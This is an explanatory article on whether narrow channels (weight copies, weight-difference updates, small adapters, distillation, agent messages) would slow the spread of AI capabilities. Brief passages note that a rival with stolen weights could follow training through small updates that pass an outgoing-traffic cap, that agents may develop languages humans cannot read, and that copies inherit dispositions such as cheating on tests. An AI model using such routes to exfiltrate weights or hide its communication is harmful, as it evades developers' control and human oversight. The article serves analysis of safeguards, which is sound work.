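# Would narrow channels for knowledge transfer between AI systems slow the spread of capabilities?

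## What a narrow channel between AI systems is

An AI system can acquire what another has learned without repeating the original training. Someone can copy the file of numbers that training produced, or train a second system on text the first one wrote. The two systems can also exchange messages while they work. These routes are called channels here, and they differ enormously in how much information they carry. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has argued that the widest channel gives digital systems a great advantage over people, who have to rely on language. If so, leaving only narrow channels open might slow the spread of abilities, including dangerous ones, from one AI system to another.

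### Weights, tokens and teachers

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how far activity in one neuron raises or lowers activity in the next. In a conversation with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson (transcript in The Singju Post), Hinton explained how training sets the weights, using the example of a network that names the animal in a picture. The weights start out random, so a picture of a bird activates the outputs for "cat", "dog" and "bird" about equally. One could adjust one weight at a time and keep each change that increases the "bird" output, but with a billion weights that each need many changes, this would take more or less forever. Backpropagation instead calculates, for all the weights at once, whether a slight increase or decrease would bring the output closer to the right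 answer. Training repeats this over many examples. A large language model has about a trillion weights, by Hinton's estimate, and everything it has learned is stored in them.

A language model is a network that continues a text. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where z is the logit. If there were only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Someone who reads the finished text sees the chosen tokens but not the scores.

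Developers usually build a new product from a base model, a network that has already learned to predict a large body of text, rather than from random weights. They then train it further, for instance to answer questions or write programs. Two systems with the same base model therefore started with the same weights, even if their later training differed.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Its original purpose was to make networks smaller. The survey *Deep Neural Network Approximation for Custom Hardware* (2019) reports that Hinton and colleagues, in one of the earliest works on the subject, suggested training a single simple model on the outputs of a group of models. It also cites evidence from Ba and colleagues, on simple tasks, that a student could perform about as well as its teachers. Training the student doesn't require access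 to the teacher's weights, and the two networks can have quite different structures.

### Hinton's comparison

Copies of one digital network can share what they learn far more directly. Hinton describes how in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, a passage from a podcast conversation with Alex Kantrowitz. Many copies of a network run on separate machines, and each receives different data. The training procedure works out how each copy's weights should change to absorb its data. The machines exchange these changes, and every copy applies the average. If n copies start from the weights w, and copy i arrives at the change Δᵢ, they all move to w + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)/n. With two copies, if one's data would raise a weight from 2.4 to 2.5 and the other's would leave it unchanged, both end at 2.45. The copies are still identical, so they can repeat the process, and each has gained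 something from data it never processed. With a trillion connections, Hinton says, they exchange on the order of a trillion bits.

People have nothing like this. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett (also transcribed at The Singju Post), Hinton estimated that a sentence contains "maybe 100 bits" of information and that two people exchange about 10 bits a second, with luck. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A twenty-token sentence could carry about 330 bits if every token were completely unpredictable. Most words in a sentence are fairly predictable, so 100 is a reasonable round figure.

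The size of the gap is much less settled than its existence. Hinton told Bartlett that digital systems are billions of times better than people at sharing information, but the abstract for his June 2025 talk, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, gives the figure as "millions of times". *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Stellar Moments' unofficial summary of a lecture in Hobart, compares a billion bits with 100, a factor of ten million. Comparing a trillion bits with 100 would give a factor of ten billion. These figures are illustrations, and they depend on the size of the model and on whether one counts bits per exchange or per second. A trillion bits for a trillion weights also allows only one bit per weight, while weight files usually hold several. But sending a trillion numbers may convey less than a trillion bits of new knowledge, since many of the changes may be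 tiny or predictable from the others.

Hinton told Tyson that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and that a person lives for two or three billion seconds. A big language model has about one per cent as many connections but gets thousands of times more experience. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, a lecture abstract, Hinton says chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person because copies of a model share what they learn. In *Can the brain do weight-sharing?*, he calls the ability to run many copies of exactly the same model the main feature that makes digital intelligence superior.

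However, only copies of the same network have this advantage. Averaging combines weights position by position, so a given weight has to do the same job in every network. That is generally not the case for networks trained from different random starting weights, and networks of different shapes can't be averaged this way at all.

### Mortal computation

Sharing weights also requires hardware that uses the same weights in the same way. Digital computers are designed to do this. Hinton explained in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this design requires high energy use and precise manufacturing, but lets the same model run on physically different machines. He calls such a model immortal because, as long as its weights are stored, new hardware can run it after the old hardware is gone.

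Hinton calls the alternative "mortal computation". Engineers would build low-power analog hardware, in which physical quantities such as voltages do the arithmetic directly, and accept that no two pieces behave quite alike. A learning procedure would then adjust the connection strengths on one piece until it performs well, making use of that piece's quirks. The procedure has to work without a good model of the hardware's analog properties, which rules out ordinary backpropagation. Hinton promised to describe one candidate in a public lecture in May 2023, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). The same connection strengths would produce different behaviour on another piece of hardware, so the knowledge is lost when the original hardware dies.

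Brains are the familiar example. Hinton told Bartlett in their interview that seeing all the connection strengths in Bartlett's brain would do him no good, because his own neurons work slightly differently and are connected slightly differently. He could still learn from Bartlett's behaviour. Similarly, an older analog machine can produce an output from an input, and a younger machine can adjust its own connections, in whatever way its hardware allows, until it produces a similar output from the same input. The knowledge ends up stored in different connection strengths. This is distillation again, and Hinton thinks it is the only way to transfer knowledge between mortal hardware. He calls education "a slow and painful process". Human cultures have accumulated their knowledge under the same constraint.

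Hinton may overstate the barrier a little. In the LessWrong post *Hinton*, the gears to ascension (2023) proposed scanning an analog chip and training a converter to fit the scan to new hardware. The copy would be inexact, but teaching could then correct it, and the writer expected the two steps together to work better than teaching alone. The proposal is a guess with no experiment behind it, but it describes something between an exact copy and a student that learns only from outputs. A commenter, nicky, argued that the freedom to duplicate a trained model is so valuable that analog machines would need to be several orders of magnitude cheaper to find broad use. If that is right, developers are unlikely to adopt mortal computation voluntarily, and digital systems will face a narrow channel only where somebody imposes one.

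### Four quantities

"Low bandwidth" can refer to at least four things, and a limit on one of them may leave the others alone.

Bandwidth in the strict sense is the number of bits a channel carries per second. At 10 bits a second, Hinton's figure for human speech, a trillion bits would take more than 3,000 years to send. Text moves between machines much faster. A model that took in 10,000 tokens a second, at five bits each, would receive a trillion bits in under eight months, and a hundred such links in parallel would take less than three days. Hinton compares machines that share weights with people who share sentences, so his comparison does not show how much slower machines would be if they had to share sentences too.

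A limit on the rate of transfer only causes delay, because a slow link that stays open can eventually deliver any amount of information. Someone who listened at 10 bits a second for two billion seconds, Hinton's round figure for a lifetime, would receive 20 billion bits. A cap on the total number of bits can prevent a transfer altogether if the knowledge doesn't fit under the cap. The amount of information a lesson provides also depends on its form. Hinton pointed out to Tyson that a network gets much less information when it is told only whether its guess was right than when it is given the correct answer. With a thousand equally likely categories, the correct answer provides about 10 bits, while a verdict of right or wrong provides at most one.

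Fidelity is how closely the receiver ends up matching the sender. A receiver can match the sender poorly and still learn the task well, as an old experiment of Hinton's shows. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview, he recalls training a network to recognise handwritten digits from examples in which half the labels were wrong. The wrong labels stayed wrong throughout, so the network never saw the same picture with a correct label that could offset the mistake. Its error rate still fell to 5 per cent or less. Such a network would agree with only about half the labels in a fresh batch with the same faults, so it imitates its source poorly, but it reads digits far more accurately than its source does. A lossy channel can therefore lower fidelity without lowering ability, at least where the errors follow no pattern that the receiver could learn.

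A narrow channel can also require the receiver to do far more computing. Averaging weights takes roughly one addition per weight for each copy that takes part, or a trillion additions per copy for a trillion weights. Training on text takes, by a common rule of thumb, about six operations per weight for every token. A billion tokens at five bits each come to five billion bits, 200 times fewer than a trillion, but a student with a trillion weights would need some 6 × 10²¹ operations to train on them, if all its weights are used at every step. That is billions of times more computing than averaging takes. For a developer with few chips, this could matter more than the speed of the link.

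These distinctions make the question more exact. If one of the four quantities is limited, how much more time or computing does a receiver need to match the sender's abilities? Does the same limit also delay the transfer of dispositions, which are behavioral tendencies such as cheating on tests? Abilities and dispositions may take very different numbers of bits to transfer, so a limit could delay one but not the other.

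### Three kinds of spread

Who sends and who receives also matters. In the first case, which Hinton describes, a single developer runs many copies of a model and merges what they learn. Keeping the weights secret from outsiders does not affect this transfer, because the developer owns every machine and already has the weights. Narrowing the channel would mean preventing the copies from merging their weight changes, or slowing the links between the machines so much that merging became impractical. Copies that learned from different data would then have to teach each other through text, much as people do.

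Between developers, the widest channel is a model's weights, which a company may publish or have stolen. In the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* of December 2024, Hinton said that releasing the weights of a large model makes misuse much easier, because others can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, for their own purposes. He called such releases "crazy". To narrow the channel, a company would keep the weights secret, so that outsiders could learn only from the model's outputs. It might perhaps restrict those outputs too, by allowing each customer fewer tokens and withholding the logits and the record of the model's reasoning. A rival's model would then be like Hinton's younger analog machine, which can learn only by imitating behaviour. But the rival's model is digital, so once it has slowly learned, its owner can copy it as often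 as they like.

The remaining case concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools and often work in teams. Their weights usually stay fixed during the work, and they share what they find through messages, notes and shared files. The receiver can use a message at once, without training, but the lesson lasts only as long as the message remains in the text the receiver reads. A narrow channel here could mean a cap on the length or number of messages, or a rule that agents write to each other in ordinary language. According to the account of Hinton's Hobart lecture at Stellar Moments, a language model turns each word into thousands of numerical features. Agents that passed those numbers on directly would send thousands of values in place of one token's 17 bits or fewer. Hinton also expects that AI systems may develop their own languages that are more efficient than English, at which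 point people could no longer follow the reasoning. A plain-language rule would thus serve two purposes, limiting how much agents can tell each other and keeping their messages open to human inspection, but it might achieve only one of them.

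## Copying weights, whole or as differences

Copying all of a model's weights transfers everything the model has learned, with higher fidelity than any other channel. The receiver can run the copy without any training. The copy has all the original's abilities, including those nobody has tested for, and all its dispositions. If the original cheats on tests or refuses certain requests, so does the copy, until somebody trains it further. The weights don't include the instructions, tools and stored notes that a developer adds to a model in a finished product. The receiver also needs a small program that describes how the weights fit together, and enough chips to run the model.

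### The cost of a full copy

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a trillion weights take up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. A link that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second can send them in about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, the same file takes about 185 days.

Measured transfers fit this arithmetic. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sending a trillion-weight model between two of Amazon's cloud regions took 87.5 minutes. For a 2-terabyte file, that is about 3 gigabits per second.

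Storing each weight in fewer bits shrinks the file in proportion:

| Bits per weight | Size of a trillion weights | Time at 1 gigabit/s | Time at 1 megabit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 terabytes | 8.9 hours | 370 days |
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |

Real formats can need slightly more. MXFP4, a 4-bit format, adds an 8-bit scale for every block of 32 weights, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight. Rounding also makes the copy inexact, unless the sender already runs the model at the lower precision. Going from 16 bits to 4 only cuts the transfer time by a factor of four, so copying over a slow link still takes a long time. Much larger savings are possible when the receiver already has a related model.

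### Sending only the weights that changed

Engineers have studied this case closely because reinforcement learning depends on it. In this training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Large projects often split the work between a group of machines that adjusts the weights, called the trainer, and other machines that run the current model to produce new attempts, called workers. After each adjustment, the workers still have the old weights and need the new ones.

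*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes PULSE, a method that sends only the weights whose stored values differ from the previous version. For a model with 7 billion weights, PULSE cut the transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the workers ended up with exactly the same bits as after a full copy. In live training over the public internet, with workers supplied by anonymous volunteers, updates averaged 108 megabytes, about 130 times smaller than the full file. At the connection's speed of roughly 400 megabits per second, such an update takes about two seconds, compared with nearly five minutes for the whole model.

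Rounding explains why so few stored weights change. The trainer keeps a 32-bit version of each weight, but the model runs on a version rounded to 16 bits, usually in a format called BF16. This format has one bit for the sign, eight for the power of two and seven for the digits, so it has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart just above 1 and about 0.00006 apart near 0.01. As a rule of thumb, a weight w has to move by about |w|/256 before its stored value changes.

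One step of reinforcement learning rarely moves a weight far enough to change its stored, rounded value. Adam, the usual training procedure, moves each weight by roughly a fixed amount per step, called the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky used a rate of 0.000003 and found that rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. At their rate, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction to move the 0.00004 or so that changes its stored value. In the five models they examined, 95 to 98 per cent of the weights were too large for one typical step to change the stored value. The small movements add up in the 32-bit version until the stored value changes.

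In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) confirmed the pattern in models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights. They tried five variants of reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-weight model, and in each of them about 99.4 per cent of the BF16 weights stayed the same from one update to the next, even though more than 99.4 per cent of the 32-bit weights changed. As the rounding explanation predicts, the share of weights that changed depended on the storage format. It was 2.4 per cent in FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds more finely than BF16, compared with 0.6 per cent in BF16 and 0.07 per cent in an 8-bit format. A lower learning rate also leaves more weights unchanged. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports that after 40 training steps on a small model, 93 per cent of the weights were identical at a learning rate of 0.000005, and 99 per cent at a tenth of that rate.

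If only 0.6 per cent of the weights change, their new values take up less than 1/160 of the space of the full file, but the update must also specify where each changed weight belongs. If each position takes 4 bytes and each value takes 2, the full file is 1/(3ρ) times as large as the update, where ρ is the fraction of weights changed. For ρ = 0.0062, that is about 54 times. Hu and colleagues instead store the gaps between positions, which mostly fit in 2 bytes, and compress the values to about 60 per cent of their size. Each changed weight then takes 3.2 bytes, and the ratio rises to about 100. In a test over 500 training steps, the weights rebuilt from such updates matched a full copy bit for bit every time.

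Companies already rely on copying weights as differences in production. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model from Cursor, describes how clusters in the United States and Europe rebuilt the model's weights from a chain of differences in ordinary cloud storage. The clusters needed no direct connection to the training machines.

### Why the saving has limits

An update of this kind works only on the exact version it modifies. Jiang and colleagues mostly send a list of bits to flip. If a stored value ends in the bits 01 and should end in 10, the update flips both bits, but the same flips produce a wrong weight if the receiver starts with a different value. Applying the update twice also fails, even on the right version, because the second pass restores the old value. The training software in *Miles v0.1* (2026) therefore labels each update with the version it applies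 to and checks the resulting weights.

The hundredfold saving is for a single step. Miahi and Belilovsky's main experiments ran for 400 steps, and at 140 megabytes per update that comes to 56 gigabytes, four times the size of the full model. Sending a difference after every step keeps a receiver up to date over a slow link, but it can take more bits in total than sending the full model once. Someone who only wants the final model would do better to wait and receive a single difference between it and the version they started from.

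By then many more weights have changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that typically 5 to 30 per cent of the weights differed, ignoring differences of 0.00001 or less. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through more than 8,000 steps, 14 per cent differed. If 14 per cent of a trillion weights changed, an update at 3.2 bytes per changed weight would take about 450 gigabytes, which is less than a quarter of the full file but much more than a hundredth.

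Sending only the changed weights saves even less after supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce written examples. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, this training changed 85 to 94 per cent of the weights. A list of each changed weight's position and value would be larger than the complete file, so the sender might as well send the whole model.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause of the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning changes few weights mainly because the model trains on text close to what it would write anyway. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the effect to low learning rates and rounding, and cite work in which training entirely in 32 bits eliminated it. The rounding explanation looks stronger for single steps, since nearly all the 32-bit weights change. Training on familiar text could still help explain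 why the total change over a long run stays modest. Either way, the saving is a by-product of how developers currently train, and a different method could remove it.

### Adapters

Developers can also decide in advance that an update will be small. They leave the base model's weights as they are and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a network contains a table of weights W with d rows and k columns, and LoRA replaces it with

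W′ = W + AB,

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and training changes only A and B. The number r, called the rank, is small. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, but with r = 1 the two added tables have only 8,192 between them. For Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the smallest possible LoRA adapter has about 3 million numbers. At 16 bits each they take up 6 megabytes, which a 1-megabit link delivers in 48 seconds. The full model would take about a day and a half.

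Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapter much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses the update

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

The tables U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, a standard calculation that splits W into separate patterns and ranks them by strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest few patterns, two in the main experiments. Each P is a small, fixed table of random numbers. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which set how the update recombines the patterns, and many layers can share the same numbers. A receiver with the base model can calculate U, Σ and V and regenerate the random tables from the same random seed, so the sender has to transmit only the v's.

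An update of 13 such numbers at 16 bits each takes 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is about two spoken sentences at Hinton's 100 bits per sentence. Morris and colleagues report that the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 76 per cent on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. Reinforcement learning restricted to these 13 numbers raised its score to 91 per cent, and with 120 numbers it reached 95. Supervised training did much worse at these sizes, reaching 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 with 120. Overall, it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

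Morris and colleagues explain the contrast by what the model has to absorb under each method. A written solution contains many details that don't matter, such as the choice of words, and supervised training gives the model no way to tell them from the steps that do. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scoring, each attempt provides at most one bit of useful information. Their GSM8K training used 7,500 problems, four attempts per problem and three passes, so the scores supplied at most 90,000 bits. Irrelevant details vary between attempts and tend to cancel out. They did not test this hypothesis separately, but it fits the results.

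They also trained the model on harder problems and tried it on six sets of questions. The scores are percentages, and the last column shows the effect of training all 7.6 billion weights:

| Test | No update | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
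| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement from full training, and 196 numbers (392 bytes) gave 87 per cent.

### Teaching a skill or drawing it out

Training 13 numbers may have raised the famous GSM8K score by less than four percentage points. Morris and colleagues write that the model started at 76 per cent, but their own results list the untrained model at 88.2 per cent, as shown above, and a smaller model with 3 billion weights at 76.0. They took the untrained and fully trained scores in the table from an earlier paper, so differences in prompting or scoring might account for part of the discrepancy. The harder tests are better evidence because the model had more room to improve, but some of those gains rest on few questions. AIME 2024 has only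 30 problems, so the rise from 3.3 to 16.0 per cent amounts to about four more correct answers.

Llama 3 models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models may have met problems like those in the tests during their original training. All the tests were in mathematics.

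The 208 bits plausibly select an approach the model could already use, since it is hard to see how so few bits could contain a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already had the necessary knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers with more intermediate steps. They also found that larger models need fewer trained numbers, which is consistent with this, since a larger model has probably learned more that an update can draw on.

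Later work extends the result beyond mathematics but leaves the same doubt. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, as the base for both teachers and students. They used reinforcement learning and an ordinary LoRA adapter to train a separate teacher for each of four areas, namely mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Each student then wrote its own answers and learned to match its teacher's probabilities for every token by adjusting only 3,984 TinyLoRA numbers. Zhu and colleagues then rounded each number to one of five levels. The resulting updates took 3,426 to 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte each, and the students kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy.

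A further test by Zhu and colleagues suggests that such an update needs to contain little new knowledge. Their mathematics update also raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions, where the accuracy they could statistically guarantee was 25.9 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy. An update trained on mathematics can hardly have supplied facts about medicine or law. However, the mathematics and general-knowledge tests both counted an answer only if the model put it inside a particular marker, so some of the improvement may reflect learning the required format. The grading of database queries had a similar rule, and the base model scored 4 per cent on them while the student scored 64.

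### What the receiver already has

These sizes differ because they measure what a particular receiver lacks. Someone with no related model needs the full 14 gigabytes of a 7-billion-weight model, or a smaller file that can still reproduce it. Someone with the previous training version may need only 108 megabytes. With the right base model, the random seed and the rest of the TinyLoRA recipe, 26 bytes can be enough for a large improvement on some mathematics tests. Zhu and colleagues leave the base weights, the seed and the positions of the adapters out of their bit counts because they assume the receiver already has them.

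The first copy of a secret model therefore takes the most data to steal. A rival who has stolen the weights once could follow later training steps with updates about a hundredth the size of the full file, provided that none is missing. For a model with a trillion weights, each update would be about 20 gigabytes, which takes under three minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second and just under two days at 1 megabit per second. The updates would be useless to a rival with a different model. A cap on outgoing traffic that is tight enough to hold back a 2-terabyte file might still let through many updates to a rival who already has the original weights.

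When a developer publishes a base model's weights, anyone can download the expensive part. Two groups with the same base model can then exchange adapters of a few megabytes or less, and a small enough adapter would fit in a short text message. It is less clear whether such a small update can also carry a disposition, because Morris et al. and Zhu et al. measured only how well the models did their tasks. An exact difference file carries every disposition of the sender's model, because applying it reproduces that model exactly.

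## Distillation: learning from another model's outputs

Unlike sharing an adapter, distillation does not require the receiver to have the same base model as the sender. Anyone who can send prompts to a teacher can train a student on its outputs. However, the student's developer has to pay for the training, and the student only approximates its teacher.

### Prompts, outputs and losses

The developer chooses a set of prompts, such as mathematics problems. The teacher produces outputs for them, and the developer trains the student to make those outputs more probable. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual version for reasoning tasks. The teacher writes a reasoning trace and an answer for each problem, and the developer keeps only the examples with correct answers, so the student learns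 from better work than the teacher produces on average.

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how poorly the student's predictions fit the data. If the developer has only the teacher's text, the loss for an output y₁ … y_N to a prompt x is

−Σₜ log₂ S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where S is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. If the developer also has the teacher's logits, the student can match the teacher's probability T(v) for every token v in the vocabulary. The loss at each position is then the KL divergence,

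KL(T‖S) = Σᵥ T(v) log₂ (T(v)/S(v)).

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the teacher has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. Its probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. One student has exactly these probabilities, while a second has those for Sydney and Melbourne swapped. If the teacher's text contains "Canberra", both students have a loss of −log₂ 0.67, or about 0.59 bits, even though only the first matches the teacher. With the full logits, the first student has a loss of zero and the second a loss of 0.22 bits, so training raises the second student's probability for Sydney and lowers its probability for Melbourne.

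Text eventually gives the same information as the logits, but it takes many samples. Averaged over those samples, the two losses differ only by a constant that the student cannot affect, so both lead towards the same student. But estimating the 24 per cent for Sydney to within about one percentage point would take roughly 1,800 samples of that one token, while the logits give the exact figure at once.

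Logits also take up far more room than text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 16 bits per score, the logits for one position take 1.6 million bits, while the chosen token takes at most 17. Engineers who control both models avoid sending all the logits. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes software that transmits only a sparse set of teacher scores. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) approximates the full comparison with 16 candidate tokens per position, whose scores would take 256 bits. Developers who distil another company's model mostly have to use text. Kajitsuka and colleagues point out that commercial services often withhold logits, and that models from different families divide text into different tokens, so their logits do not line up.

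### Three grades of access

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how much each kind of access helps. Their teacher receives *p* different prompts and has *a* possible answers to each, choosing each answer with a fixed probability. The student gets *n* samples. Its error is half the sum of the absolute differences between its answer probabilities and the teacher's, averaged over the prompts. The student that swapped Sydney and Melbourne has an error of about 0.15.

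If the student sees only the teacher's chosen answers, it has to estimate probabilities by counting, and its error falls as √(pa/n). If the teacher also reveals the probability of each answer it chose, the student knows that probability exactly once the answer has come up. The remaining error comes from answers that have not come up yet, and it falls as pa/n. If the teacher reveals the probabilities of all answers, one sample per prompt is enough, so the error comes only from prompts that have not come up and falls as p/n.

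Without constant factors, the formulas give the following requirements for 1,000 prompts with 100 possible answers each. The bit counts assume 16 bits per probability and 6.6 bits to name an answer.

| The student receives | Samples for an error of 0.1 | Bits for an error of 0.1 | Samples for an error of 0.01 | Bits for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers | 10 million | 66 million | 1 billion | 6.6 billion |
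| Chosen answers and their probabilities | 1 million | 23 million | 10 million | 230 million |
| All probabilities | 10,000 | 16 million | 100,000 | 160 million |

At the looser target, full access cuts the number of samples by a factor of 1,000 but the number of bits by a factor of only about four. If a provider hides its logits, a student therefore needs many more queries, but the total information it needs may change much less. At the tighter target, full access cuts the number of bits by a factor of about 40.

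At the middle grade, the choice of loss matters. Zhao and Zhu proved that one obvious choice, weighting each term of the text loss by the probability the teacher revealed, generally produces a biased student however many samples it gets. The student's probabilities approach the squares of the teacher's, rescaled to add up to one. In the Australian example, 67, 24 and 9 per cent would become about 87, 12 and 2. Minimising the squared difference between the logarithms of the student's and teacher's probabilities avoids this bias and achieves the faster rate.

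These are worst-case results. When the teacher nearly always gives the same answer to a prompt, even the chosen answers alone can reduce the error as 1/n. The theory also treats each prompt separately and assumes the student starts with no knowledge. Real students generalise from one prompt to another and have usually been trained on much of the internet before distillation begins, so they need far fewer samples than the formulas suggest.

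Experiments with small networks suggest that the teacher's probabilities matter most when the student is tiny. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024) trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was greater than 4. The teacher had 512 neurons and was 98.3 per cent accurate. A student with four neurons reached 95.6 per cent when it learned from the teacher's probabilities, but only 88.8 per cent when it learned from the correct labels alone. With eight neurons, the figures were 96.6 and 95.8 per cent.

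### Recovering the teacher, and what it memorised

In one simple case, a student with enough logits becomes an exact copy of the teacher. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) studies linear classifiers, which multiply each of d input numbers by a weight, add the results and classify the input as yes or no by the sign of the sum. For each input x, the student receives the teacher's probability σ(w·x), where w is the teacher's list of weights and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Reversing σ gives the logit w·x, so each example provides one linear equation for the d unknown weights. With d or more examples, the student almost always recovers all the weights.

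A teacher with the weights 1 and 2 gives a probability of 0.731 for the input (1, 0), which corresponds to a weighted sum of 1, and 0.953 for (1, 1), which corresponds to a sum of 3. Those two equations are enough to recover both weights. If the teacher gave only its answers, both would be "yes", and countless other pairs of weights would fit them. A student trained on only the first example would learn the weights 1 and 0, because training cannot change weights in directions the examples do not cover, so the second weight would stay at its starting value of 0. In this setting, a limit on the number of examples has a sharp threshold, above which distillation is as good as copying the weights file.

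Large language models are not linear, and nobody has recovered one this way, but a weaker form of the effect occurs in GPT-2, an early language model. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a GPT-2 teacher to memorise 6,000 sequences of three random numbers. They assigned each sequence at random to one of 1,000 classes, so no rule could predict the class. Students that also started from GPT-2 then learned from the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences and were tested on the rest. Students that trained on 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the sequences classified 21, 52 and 65 per cent of the unseen ones correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

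The likely reason is that the teacher stores everything it has memorised in the same weights, so its scores for one sequence also depend on what it learned from the others. A student that reproduces enough of these scores also comes to resemble the teacher on other inputs. For linear classifiers, Behrens and Zdeborová found the same threshold as Phuong and Lampert. When each example consisted of 1,600 input numbers, a student recovered nearly all the held-out answers after training on roughly 1,600 examples.

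The small scores turn out to be important. To make them count, the experiments divided all logits by a "temperature" of 20 before converting them to probabilities. At that temperature, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 35, 33 and 32 per cent instead of 67, 24 and 9. At temperatures near zero, only the top answer remains and the leak disappears. In a simpler network, setting the smallest probabilities to zero also reduced what the students learned about unseen data. Sending only the top few scores may therefore save bandwidth and block much of this leak at the same time, although Behrens and Zdeborová offer that only as a hypothesis. (Plain outputs can carry hidden traits too, but by a different experiment's evidence.)

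### Grading the student's own attempts

A student that trains on its teacher's solutions learns only from situations the teacher gets into. If the student later makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from text unlike anything it trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely. This is a bigger problem for long outputs, because a student that makes one mistake per 1,000 tokens on average will finish a 5,000-token solution without a mistake less than 1 per cent of the time.

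On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from an AI company, compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your moves. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens. The reward for each token is log₂ T − log₂ S. If the student gave a token a probability of 1/2 and the teacher gave it 1/32, the reward is −4 bits, and training makes that choice less likely. On average, this reduces KL(S‖T), the reverse of the divergence above. The reverse divergence mainly penalises the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, whereas the forward one mainly penalises leaving out things the teacher would write.

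In one example from Thinking Machines, a student was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan and treated the question as plain arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, and the wrong final answer received almost none because it followed predictably from what came before. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the student would have learned only that its answer was wrong. The teacher also sends little data, just one number for each token the student wrote.

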